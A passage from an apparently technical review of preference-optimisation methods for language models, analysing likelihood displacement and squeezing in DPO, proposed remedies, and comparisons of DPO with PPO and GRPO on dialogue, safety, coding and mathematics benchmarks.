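The direction of these correlations is more trustworthy than their size. Only three items tested logic, and LLaMA-2's logic score was nearly flat across the sweep, so a correlation of −0.91 can reflect very small changes. β also varied between runs, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from the margin's. Mistral scored best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at $\beta = 0.02$. Pollanen presents this as a benchmark gain that hides a loss of reasoning, but Mistral's logic score at that setting was −0.02, close to its best value of +0.16 and well above its worst of −0.65.

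Pollanen also reports that the effects of a high β persist after β is lowered. Over five random seeds, Mistral's average logic score was +0.29 after 200 updates at $\beta = 0.01$, but −0.12 after 200 updates at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The second schedule was twice as long, so the extra training could explain the difference. A run of 400 updates at 0.01 would have separated the two explanations.

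## Why the probability of both responses can fall

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the pattern seen earlier in Pythia-410M, in which the average log-probability of a dataset's chosen responses falls while the loss improves. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones, such as equally good rewordings, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

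### How one step can lower both

Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the policy's parameters. A small DPO step changes those log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c) = \kappa\,(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r) = \kappa\,(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2),$$

where $\kappa$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. As Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, the chosen response falls when $g_c\cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. This requires gradients that point in similar directions, and a longer gradient for the rejected response than for the chosen one. The rejected response then falls even further. For example, if $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, the chosen response falls by $0.6\kappa$ and the rejected one by $2.4\kappa$.

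Jian and colleagues also conclude that the gap between the two probabilities never shrinks. This is true of log-probabilities, but not of the probabilities themselves. If a training step cuts a chosen response's probability of 0.9 by 1% and a rejected response's probability of 0.1 by 2%, the gap narrows from 0.800 to 0.793.

The gradients of two responses can be similar partly because the responses share tokens. Over a shared opening the gradients cancel, so it has no effect on the update. After the responses first differ, they often contain the same words in slightly different contexts. The network represents those contexts similarly, so lowering a word's probability in the rejected response also lowers it in the chosen one.

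The upward push from the chosen response usually outweighs the downward push from the rejected one. The downward push is stronger when the rejected response is longer, because more tokens contribute to it, and when the rejected tokens are unlikely, because unlikely tokens have larger gradients. DPO makes rejected tokens less likely, so the downward push can become the larger of the two partway through training. Jian and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, where the chosen responses' log-probability rose slowly and then declined as $\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r$ went from positive to negative.

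### Where the lost probability goes

Displacement can occur even with one-token responses and a single training prompt. Razin and colleagues showed this by training models with DPO on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one prompt per run. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

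| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "no"; several of "yes" |

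The first row shows a harmless case. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar words made words with the opposite meaning more likely.

A language model summarises the text so far as a vector, the hidden state, and has a fixed-length vector $W_v$ for each token $v$. The dot product of the hidden state and $W_v$ is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction $W_c - W_r$, where $c$ is the chosen token and $r$ is the rejected token, so each token's logit changes in proportion to $W_v\cdot(W_c - W_r)$.

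Suppose the vectors for No and Never differ in only one direction, where No is at −2, Never is at −3 and Yes is at +2. Then $W_c - W_r$ is +1 in that direction. A step that raises the log-odds of No over Never by 1 changes the logits of No, Never and Yes by −2, −3 and +2. Probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5% become 24%, 1% and 75%. The loss falls because No is now 23 times as likely as Never, up from 8.5 times, but the policy now mostly answers Yes.

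For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden states along the two responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the condition for a fall in the chosen response, with hidden states in place of gradients, and needs only one forward pass over the data. To test it, the pairs in UltraFeedback were ranked by score, and separate training runs used 512 pairs around each of five percentiles. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more on higher-scoring pairs and rose on the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance did not predict displacement, so a pair whose responses differ by only a few words is not necessarily a bad one.

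### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the lost probability to the softmax itself. Suppose a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $r$ by acting directly on the logits. The logit of $r$ falls by $\eta(1-\pi_r)$, and the logit of every other token $v$ rises by $\eta\pi_v$, so the most likely tokens gain most. For a small step, the log-probability of each other token changes by

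$$\Delta\log\pi_v \approx \eta\Big(\pi_v + \pi_r - \sum_u \pi_u^2\Big).$$

The sum of the squared token probabilities is the chance that two tokens sampled independently from the policy match, which is high when a few tokens dominate. If the rejected token is already very unlikely, training against it also lowers the probability of nearly every token whose probability is below that sum.

The table shows a step with $\eta = 1$ on five tokens.

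| Token | Before | After lowering E | After lowering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45.0% | 50.9% | 62.0% |
| B | 30.0% | 29.2% | 13.1% |
| C | 15.0% | 12.6% | 15.3% |
| D | 9.0% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| E | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Lowering E frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains about six points, mostly from B, C and D. If C were a good response, it would lose probability only because the policy had learned to avoid E. Lowering B, which is a common response, slightly raises C's probability.

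Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why on-policy pairs may work better. A rejected response from a fixed dataset is often one the policy would hardly ever generate, like E, while a response sampled from the policy is more likely to resemble B.

The example includes only the downward push on the rejected response, but DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the two pushes cancel on all other logits, so squeezing as in the example begins only after the responses diverge. Its effect on the chosen response then depends on how the network generalises between contexts, and Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated.

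In the experiments, which used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, DPO on fixed pairs made chosen responses, rejected responses and rewordings of both less likely. To find out what had become more likely, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the policy's most likely token at each position along the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, so the policy had become much more confident in its next-token predictions. However, each of these tokens was predicted from the chosen text before it, not from the earlier top tokens, so together they may not form a response that the policy would write. The measurement therefore doesn't show which complete responses became more likely.

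Jian and colleagues tested complete responses on a single question, 11 × 12. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to prefer five correct answers over five incorrect ones, with the model's most likely response in neither set. That response gained probability during training, but so did the chosen answers. Squeezing can therefore occur without displacement. Displacement is an outcome and squeezing is one possible cause, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms. The paper attributes squeezing to downward updates that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and it proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

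### A response missing from the dataset

Xu and colleagues use a small example to show how much freedom the DPO loss leaves the policy. The example has three possible responses and only one preference pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy PPO finds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

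The loss is $\log\big(1 + (\pi_2/\pi_1)^\beta\big)$, which is at its minimum whenever $\pi_2 = 0$ and $\pi_1 > 0$. A policy that answers $y_3$ 90% of the time and $y_1$ the other 10% therefore has the same loss as one that always answers $y_1$. PPO cannot reach the first policy, because the reference never gives $y_3$ and the KL penalty is therefore infinite.

With a more realistic reference, PPO's protection is weaker. Suppose $y_3$ has a reference probability of 1%, the other two responses share the rest equally, and $\beta = 0.1$. The policy with 90% on $y_3$ then has a KL divergence of 3.89, compared with 0.70 for always producing $y_1$, so its KL penalty is only 0.32 reward units larger. If the reward model mistakenly scores $y_3$ 0.5 above $y_1$, the optimal policy produces $y_3$ about three times as often as $y_1$.

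The example shows only that DPO may end with 90% on $y_3$. If a policy can adjust each response's logit separately, DPO raises the logit for $y_1$, lowers the one for $y_2$ and leaves the one for $y_3$ unchanged, so $y_3$ becomes less likely. The probability of $y_3$ can rise only if the logits share parameters, as in the Yes and No experiments. Xu and colleagues also trained a small neural network on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23.

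Sampling $y_3$ and labelling it would correct the policy, provided the judge prefers $y_1$. Once the data include both $y_1$ over $y_2$ and $y_1$ over $y_3$, only a policy that always answers $y_1$ minimises the loss. If the policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 90% and $y_1$ 10%, 18% of fresh pairs contain both. Under the reference above, which gives $y_3$ a probability of 1%, each of those pairs has a margin of −0.61 and a gradient weight of 0.65, so the correction is strong.

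But the repair has to happen before $y_3$ has nearly all the probability. At 99%, only 2% of fresh pairs contain both responses, and at 100%, none do. If the judge mistakenly prefers $y_3$, fresh pairs reinforce the error.

Xu and colleagues tested DPO with fresh preference pairs on a safety dataset, using Llama-2-7B. After supervised fine-tuning on safe responses and DPO on the fixed dataset, the model gave safe answers 71.8% of the time. One round of training on new responses labeled by a reward model raised this to 86.7%, and a second to 99.7%. Helpfulness fell from −1.62 to −3.22 in the first round and had recovered only to −2.96 by the fourth. Both the responses and the source of the labels changed, so it is unclear from these runs how much of the gain came from correcting displaced probability.

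### Displacement with a model's own responses

Response pairs sampled from the policy's starting checkpoint can still cause catastrophic displacement. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained the model to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in the same experiment.

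The models already refused most of the prompts, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. A reward model then chose which refusal to prefer, which is much like preferring "No" over "Never". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but when more were kept, the refusal rate fell again.

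Xu and colleagues found something similar with their fixed dataset. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. But the second step lowered the helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86, because the model had learned from the safe pairs which safe answers were more helpful.

Razin and colleagues sampled their pairs from the model before training it. If they had sampled again during training, some pairs would have contained a refusal and a harmful answer, and such pairs tend to have low CHES scores. Fresh sampling might therefore have stopped the decline, but they did not test this.

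### Does the rejected response dominate the gradient?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer another explanation, based on the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_c} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_c}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_r} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_r}.$$

The derivative for the rejected response is larger than the one for the chosen response by a factor of $\pi_c/\pi_r$. As $\pi_r$ approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit (for $\beta < 1$), while the one for the chosen response vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected responses, which spreads probability over responses outside the dataset.

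However, training changes the probabilities only through the policy's parameters. A small parameter change alters $\pi_r$ by about $\pi_r$ times the change in $\log\pi_r$, and this factor of $\pi_r$ cancels the $1/\pi_r$ in the derivative. For example, if $\pi_c = 0.1$, $\pi_r = 0.001$ and $\beta\,\sigma(-m) = 0.05$, the derivatives of the loss are −0.5 and +50 with respect to the probabilities, but −0.05 and +0.05 with respect to the log-probabilities. The parameter update therefore gives $g_c$ and $g_r$ equal and opposite weights, however unlikely the rejected response becomes.

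The same mistake affects their comparison with reward models. They show that a reward model's loss has equal and opposite derivatives with respect to the two scores, and they give this as a reason why PPO avoids the problem. But a score corresponds to β times a log-probability change, not to a probability, and DPO's derivatives with respect to that quantity are also equal and opposite. Differentiating the reward model's loss with respect to $e^{r}$ instead of $r$ produces the same imbalance that they found in DPO. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues concede that the token-level gradients are "at the same scale level", but they maintain that the problem still affects whole responses.

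The lengths of $g_c$ and $g_r$ can still create an imbalance, as in the condition for both responses to fall, but this imbalance does not grow without limit as $\pi_r$ approaches zero. As the weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks, it weakens both pushes by the same factor.

### Four sources of training pairs

Yan and colleagues also tested how the source of the responses affects DPO on mathematics problems. For the on-policy pairs, they used the best and worst of eight samples, as judged by GPT-4. For the off-policy pairs, they used the dataset's own solutions as chosen responses and a Qwen model's answers as rejected ones. The table gives the share of answers that received the top score from GPT-4, averaged over two test sets, and the change in the chosen responses' log-probability per token.

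| Chosen | Rejected | Top scores, 13B | Top scores, 33B | Change in chosen, 13B | Change in chosen, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 32.2% | 44.5% | | |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% | −0.050 | −0.003 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% | +0.051 | +0.158 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% | +0.068 | +0.002 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% | +0.085 | +0.057 |

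Training helped Baichuan2-13B most when both responses were on-policy and harmed it most when neither was. Baichuan2-33B also did best with on-policy pairs, but fully off-policy pairs gave the second-best result, an improvement on the starting model.

Two problems make the 13B results harder to interpret. The reported averages swap the weights of the two test sets. With the correct weights, the shares are 20.1% before DPO, 23.6% with on-policy pairs and 15.9% with off-policy pairs, so the order is the same. More seriously, the 13B model, which showed the stronger pattern, never trained on its own responses. Its "on-policy" responses came from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models write similarly, but the 13B model assigned these responses an average log-probability of about −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 for the 33B model.

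The results also contradict the idea that on-policy data works better because it reduces displacement. The chosen responses became less likely only when both responses were on-policy, which was the best condition for both models. For the 13B model, a fall of 0.05 in log-probability per token adds up to 15 over a 300-token solution. Yan and colleagues emphasise that the probability of the rejected responses fell most slowly in this condition, but that does not establish why the model improved.

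Some fall is to be expected when the pairs come from the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen response's likelihood. Over the reference's own responses, the average log-probability change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

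which is never positive. If the chosen responses are a representative sample from the reference, they must therefore fall on average. "Inevitably" is too strong, because the chosen member of a pair is not a random sample. When both members come from the reference, the constraint applies to the two together, so the chosen responses can rise on average only if the rejected ones fall by more.

In online and semi-online DPO on mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the chosen responses' log-probabilities did not fall substantially. This measurement differs from the one on a fixed dataset because online training produces new chosen responses at every step, and the current policy necessarily assigns fairly high probability to its own samples. The policy's outputs also became less random in those runs, which tends to raise the log-probability of new samples. An earlier chosen response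 could have become much less likely without affecting the measurement, so the result does not establish that fresh pairs prevent displacement.

Lanchantin and colleagues also added a loss term that directly raises the chosen response's likelihood, but it did not help. This is better evidence that displacement did little harm in their runs. However, every pair contrasted a correct answer with an incorrect one, so the result may not extend to pairs of near-identical refusals.

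### Why PPO has no fixed response to suppress

PPO also lowers the probability of responses that score below expectation. But it draws new samples from the policy, so a response that becomes rare soon stops appearing in the batches, and the updates that lower its probability taper off. Offline DPO trains on the same rejected response in every pass over the data, with a weight that depends on the pair's margin, not on how often the policy would generate the response.

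The KL penalty in PPO also counteracts excessive suppression of a response. With $\beta = 0.05$, if the policy samples a response whose log-probability has fallen 20 below the reference, that response receives an extra reward of 1. Clipping also restrains the updates on each batch.

Sampling from the policy itself also largely cancels squeezing. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so lowering the log-probability of every sample equally has no net effect, and only the differences between their advantages matter. This cancellation does not occur when the rejected response comes from another model.

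This cancellation holds on average and for fresh samples. Some squeezing remains when batches are small or when the same batch is used for several updates. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which also samples new responses at each iteration, and defines a score that identifies potentially harmful tokens before the update. Like PPO, online DPO cannot keep suppressing a response that the policy no longer generates.

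### Likelihood terms

The most direct remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)$, to the DPO loss with weight $\alpha$. The weight on $g_c$ becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \alpha$. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the DPO part vanishes as the margin grows, while $\alpha$ stays constant. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, $\alpha$ is already 20 times as large as the DPO part at the start of training. Training then consists mostly of imitating the chosen responses, which can move the policy far from the reference.

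The term does work as an anchor. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, it prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering the data raised refusals further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline in the probability of chosen responses, but it includes no run without the term, so we can't tell how far the probability would otherwise have fallen.

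DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen response's probability falls below its value under the reference model. This discourages such a fall but does not rule it out. Cho and colleagues object that driving the rejected response's probability to zero still minimises the loss, whatever happens to the chosen response.

### Bounded rejected terms

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can improve through the rejected response. It replaces $\pi_\theta(y_r|x)$ in the margin with the mixture

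$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r|x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x),$$

which cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, eliminating the rejected response altogether adds only 0.07 to the margin. Any further improvement has to come from the chosen response.

If the loss on a single pair falls at every step, this guarantees that the chosen response's probability stays at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference value. The guarantee may not hold for every pair in a large dataset, since the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises. The limit also has a drawback when a pair has one hard label, because the optimal policy then gives the chosen response every time.

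Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO is simpler and uses a smaller β for the rejected response than for the chosen one. With β set to 0.08 for rejected responses and 0.1 for chosen ones, the 33B model's top-score share rose from 29.9% to 30.1% on their MATH test set and from 80.2% to 81.2% on the other test set. Both gains are within sampling error.

### Gradient gating

Gate-DPO, from Mouiche and Bahi, eases the push on an unlikely rejected response by multiplying its log-probability change by

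$$\sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The multiplier is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $s = 0.02$. Closing the gate also reduces the margin in the loss, so the chosen response keeps more of its gradient weight.

Their comparison on Pythia-410M also covered other remedies and the effect on unrelated responses. The figures are changes in log-probability.

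| Method | Mechanism | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | trains on both responses before DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | weakens every rejected term on a schedule | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | finite target for the margin | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | fixed targets for the implicit rewards | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | weakens unlikely rejected terms | +1.17 | −1.42 |

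Cal-DPO did nearly as well as Gate-DPO without a gate, so a method can prevent the fall without taking each response's current probability into account. Both methods limit how much the margin can grow from a drop in the rejected response's probability alone.

Extended fine-tuning, proposed by Ren and Sutherland, first trains the model on the rejected responses to make them more likely, so that lowering their probability later causes less squeezing. In their test, the resulting model won 69% of comparisons with ordinary DPO after four epochs when judged by ChatGPT, and 60% when judged by Claude. In Mouiche and Bahi's runs, the method did not stop the probability of the chosen responses from falling. The two experiments used different measures, and a model's answers can improve even as the chosen responses in its training data become less likely.

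### Other divergences

A different remedy is to replace the KL divergence in the shared objective. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider penalties of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t) = t\log t$. For suitable choices of $f$, the DPO derivation gives a loss in which $f'(t_y)$ replaces the log-probability change.

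They then prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises only the responses in the dataset, so probability can move to unseen responses without penalty. If an unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the best policy lowers the probability of every response in the data until $t$ is at or below the point where $f$ is smallest. For the KL divergence, this point is $t = 1/e$, so both responses in a pair drop to at most 37% of their reference probability. Avoiding this outcome requires a function whose minimum is at $t = 1$ or higher.

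The SquaredPO loss uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, where $t$ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. It works like DPO with β divided by $t$ for each response. When a rejected response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, the margin grows by 2.3 at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 0.23 in DPO, so the loss levels off much sooner and there is less pressure to lower the probability further. If the chosen response's probability falls, its effective β rises, which strengthens the push to raise it again.

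The same formula also limits how far training raises a chosen response's probability, because $\log t/t$ peaks at $t = e$. Once the response is more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference, raising its probability further increases the loss. For a long response, whose log-probability may be in the hundreds, this limit allows a change of only one unit. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a summarisation dataset and found less displacement than with DPO, and competitive results on general benchmarks. The limit could be a disadvantage on a task where the policy has to move far from its starting point.

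## How much reward each method attains

Outdated pairs and displaced probability matter only if they make the trained model worse. Several research groups have trained the same model with DPO and with PPO or GRPO and compared the results. PPO usually beats DPO trained on a fixed dataset. When DPO gets fresh pairs, the difference shrinks, and in some tests DPO does better.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

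A fair comparison changes only the training method. It uses the same starting model, prompts, reward source, number of sampled responses, tuning effort and KL divergence from the reference. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, ask for only some of these conditions, namely the same reward model, prompts and generation budget. They admit that their own experiment doesn't meet them, because it compares a method that uses a reward model with DPO, which does not. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) addresses the KL condition by using the trade-off between reward and KL as its main measure.

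Each of these conditions can change a result as much as the choice between DPO and PPO. The table gives one measured example for each condition.

| Condition | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained instead of fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B (Xu and colleagues) | PPO's lead over DPO on a coding test grew from 2.3 to 13.6 points |
| Prompts and preference data | One subset instead of the full dialogue dataset (Xu and colleagues) | PPO's reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602 |
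| Reward source | A 70B instead of a 13B reward model (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*) | Accuracy on school mathematics after PPO rose from 53% to 58% |
| Sampled responses | Eight instead of four per prompt (Lanchantin and colleagues) | GRPO's accuracy on Math500 rose from 55.7% to 58.1% |
| Tuning effort | Tuned instead of basic PPO (Xu and colleagues) | Share of introductory coding problems solved rose from 18.0% to 44.4% |
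| KL divergence | β of 0.2 instead of 0.1 (Xu and colleagues) | PPO's dialogue reward fell from 0.718 to 0.629 |

The KL condition is the hardest to meet, because the same β can lead to different KL divergences in the two methods. Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods at equal KL on their film-review task, and DPO won. None of the larger studies below reports its main results at equal KL.

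### Dialogue and safety in 2024

Xu and colleagues ran a broad comparison before most of the work on online DPO. For dialogue, they trained Llama-2-7B on a public dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons. Offline DPO used the dataset's pairs, while iterative DPO used the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model. A reward model not used in training scored the results, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model on 100 queries.

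| Method | Reward | Wins against the starting model | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | | |
| Offline DPO | 0.611 | 53 | 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 | 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 | 13 |

GPT-4 also compared the trained models directly. PPO beat iterative DPO on 36 queries and lost on 28, with 36 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur almost 40% of the time. PPO's 42 wins and 30 losses against offline DPO are not conclusive either. The order is clearer in the reward scores, but the methods may have reached very different KL divergences. With β at 0.2, PPO's reward was 0.629, below iterative DPO's 0.678.

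The safety results favour PPO more clearly. Llama-2-7B gave safe answers 99.9% of the time after iterative DPO and 99.5% after PPO, but its helpfulness score was −2.96 after DPO and +1.69 after PPO. PPO achieved this even though its starting checkpoint lacked the extra fine-tuning on safe responses that the DPO runs had. When PPO started from the checkpoint with that fine-tuning, it reached 99.6% safety and a helpfulness score of +4.47.

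### Competitive programming

The gaps were widest on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests, where a program counts as correct if it passes the test cases. On APPS, the score is the share of problems that at least one of five programs solves. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, runs them on public tests, and submits ten to hidden tests. The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for CodeLlama-34B.

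| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | | | | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

On CodeContests, PPO beat the previous record of 16.4%, set by AlphaCode, a larger model. DPO made the starting model worse on both sets. Xu and colleagues stress that correctness can be measured nearly perfectly with the test cases, and conclude that DPO is unsatisfactory on hard tasks even with accurate labels.

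But a pair can be labelled accurately without being on-policy. For APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, and if all five failed, the dataset's own solution served as the chosen response. On the test problems, five attempts by the starting model all failed 61% of the time at the introductory level, 90% at the interview level and 96% at the competition level. The model probably did better on the training problems, but many of the chosen programs must still have come from the dataset. Those pairs combine an off-policy chosen response with an on-policy rejected one. In mathematics, training on that combination barely changed the performance of either of Yan and colleagues' models. On CodeContests, offline DPO trained entirely on programs from the dataset.

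PPO also sampled more programs per problem. It trained for 16 epochs on these tasks, while DPO trained for one because it was already making the model worse. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, DPO's five attempts include a correct program 10% of the time. PPO's 16 attempts, one per epoch, include one 28% of the time, even if the policy never improves. PPO could therefore find correct programs for problems where DPO had to use the correct programs in the dataset.

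The score of 0% comes from a run that collapsed, in which Xu and colleagues report that the model produced many meaningless snippets of code after one epoch. The result shows that DPO can fail badly on such pairs, but not what a working DPO run would score. PPO was not reliable across model sizes either. With the 7B model, it solved 29.4% of introductory problems, slightly below the starting model's 30.0%.

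### Offline DPO against PPO with the same labels

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* controls the preference data more tightly. It used Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and five preference datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 pairs. DPO trained directly on the pairs, while PPO used prompts from the same dataset and a reward model trained on the same pairs. The scores are averages over six categories of ability, measured with 11 benchmarks. Before preference training, the model scored 56.8.

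| Dataset | Offline DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of dataset mattered far more, since DPO's scores ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across datasets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly concludes from several comparisons that DPO and its variants are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, and that data often matters more than the algorithm.

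PPO's advantage over DPO varied by ability. PPO scored higher in coding on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. It also averaged 2.3 points higher in safety, but all of that gain came from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. Their safety scores were within a point of each other on each of the other four datasets. PPO scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness on average. The PPO models also wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems much more often, which may explain part of their gain in reasoning.

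DPO and PPO used the same preference labels, but PPO also sampled new responses throughout training. Its 0.7-point lead therefore combines the effects of fresh samples, a separate reward model and PPO's loss. Swamy and colleagues got a large gain on summarisation by adding fresh samples and a separate reward model while keeping the DPO loss, so PPO's lead is weak evidence that its loss is better than DPO's.

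Yan and colleagues compared the methods by training Baichuan2-33B to write poems in a required format and slogans of a required length. They scored each output on several criteria.

| Task and criterion | Before training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem: number of rows | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Poem: words per row | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Poem: rhythm | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Poem: tone pattern | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
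| Poem: title | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Slogan: word count | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Slogan: content | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on six of the seven criteria, but most of the gaps were small compared with the improvement both methods made. Without the title criterion, PPO's lead in average poem score falls from 0.07 to about 0.03. Yan and colleagues attribute DPO's lower scores to its tendency to suppress rejected responses. When describing this experiment, they do not say whether DPO's pairs were on-policy, so stale pairs could also explain the lower scores.

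*OpenRLHF* (2024), which introduces an open-source training framework, reports that PPO beat the fine-tuned starting model in 63.5% of comparisons and DPO beat it in 60.1%. The paper suggests that DPO is more sensitive to unfamiliar samples, but chance alone could explain the gap, since the test had only 160 prompts and each win rate has a standard error of 3.8 points. PPO's answers were also 12% longer.

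### Making DPO's pairs fresher

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the correct one. In instruction following, the model trained on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored its responses. Within each task, all the methods used the same prompts, reward source, learning rate and batch size.

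The table shows average accuracy over 50 sampled answers per problem. Here $s$ is the number of updates between synchronisations of the generator.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO ($s = \infty$) | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 100$) | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 10$) | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
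| Online DPO ($s = 1$) | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO ($s = 1$) | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

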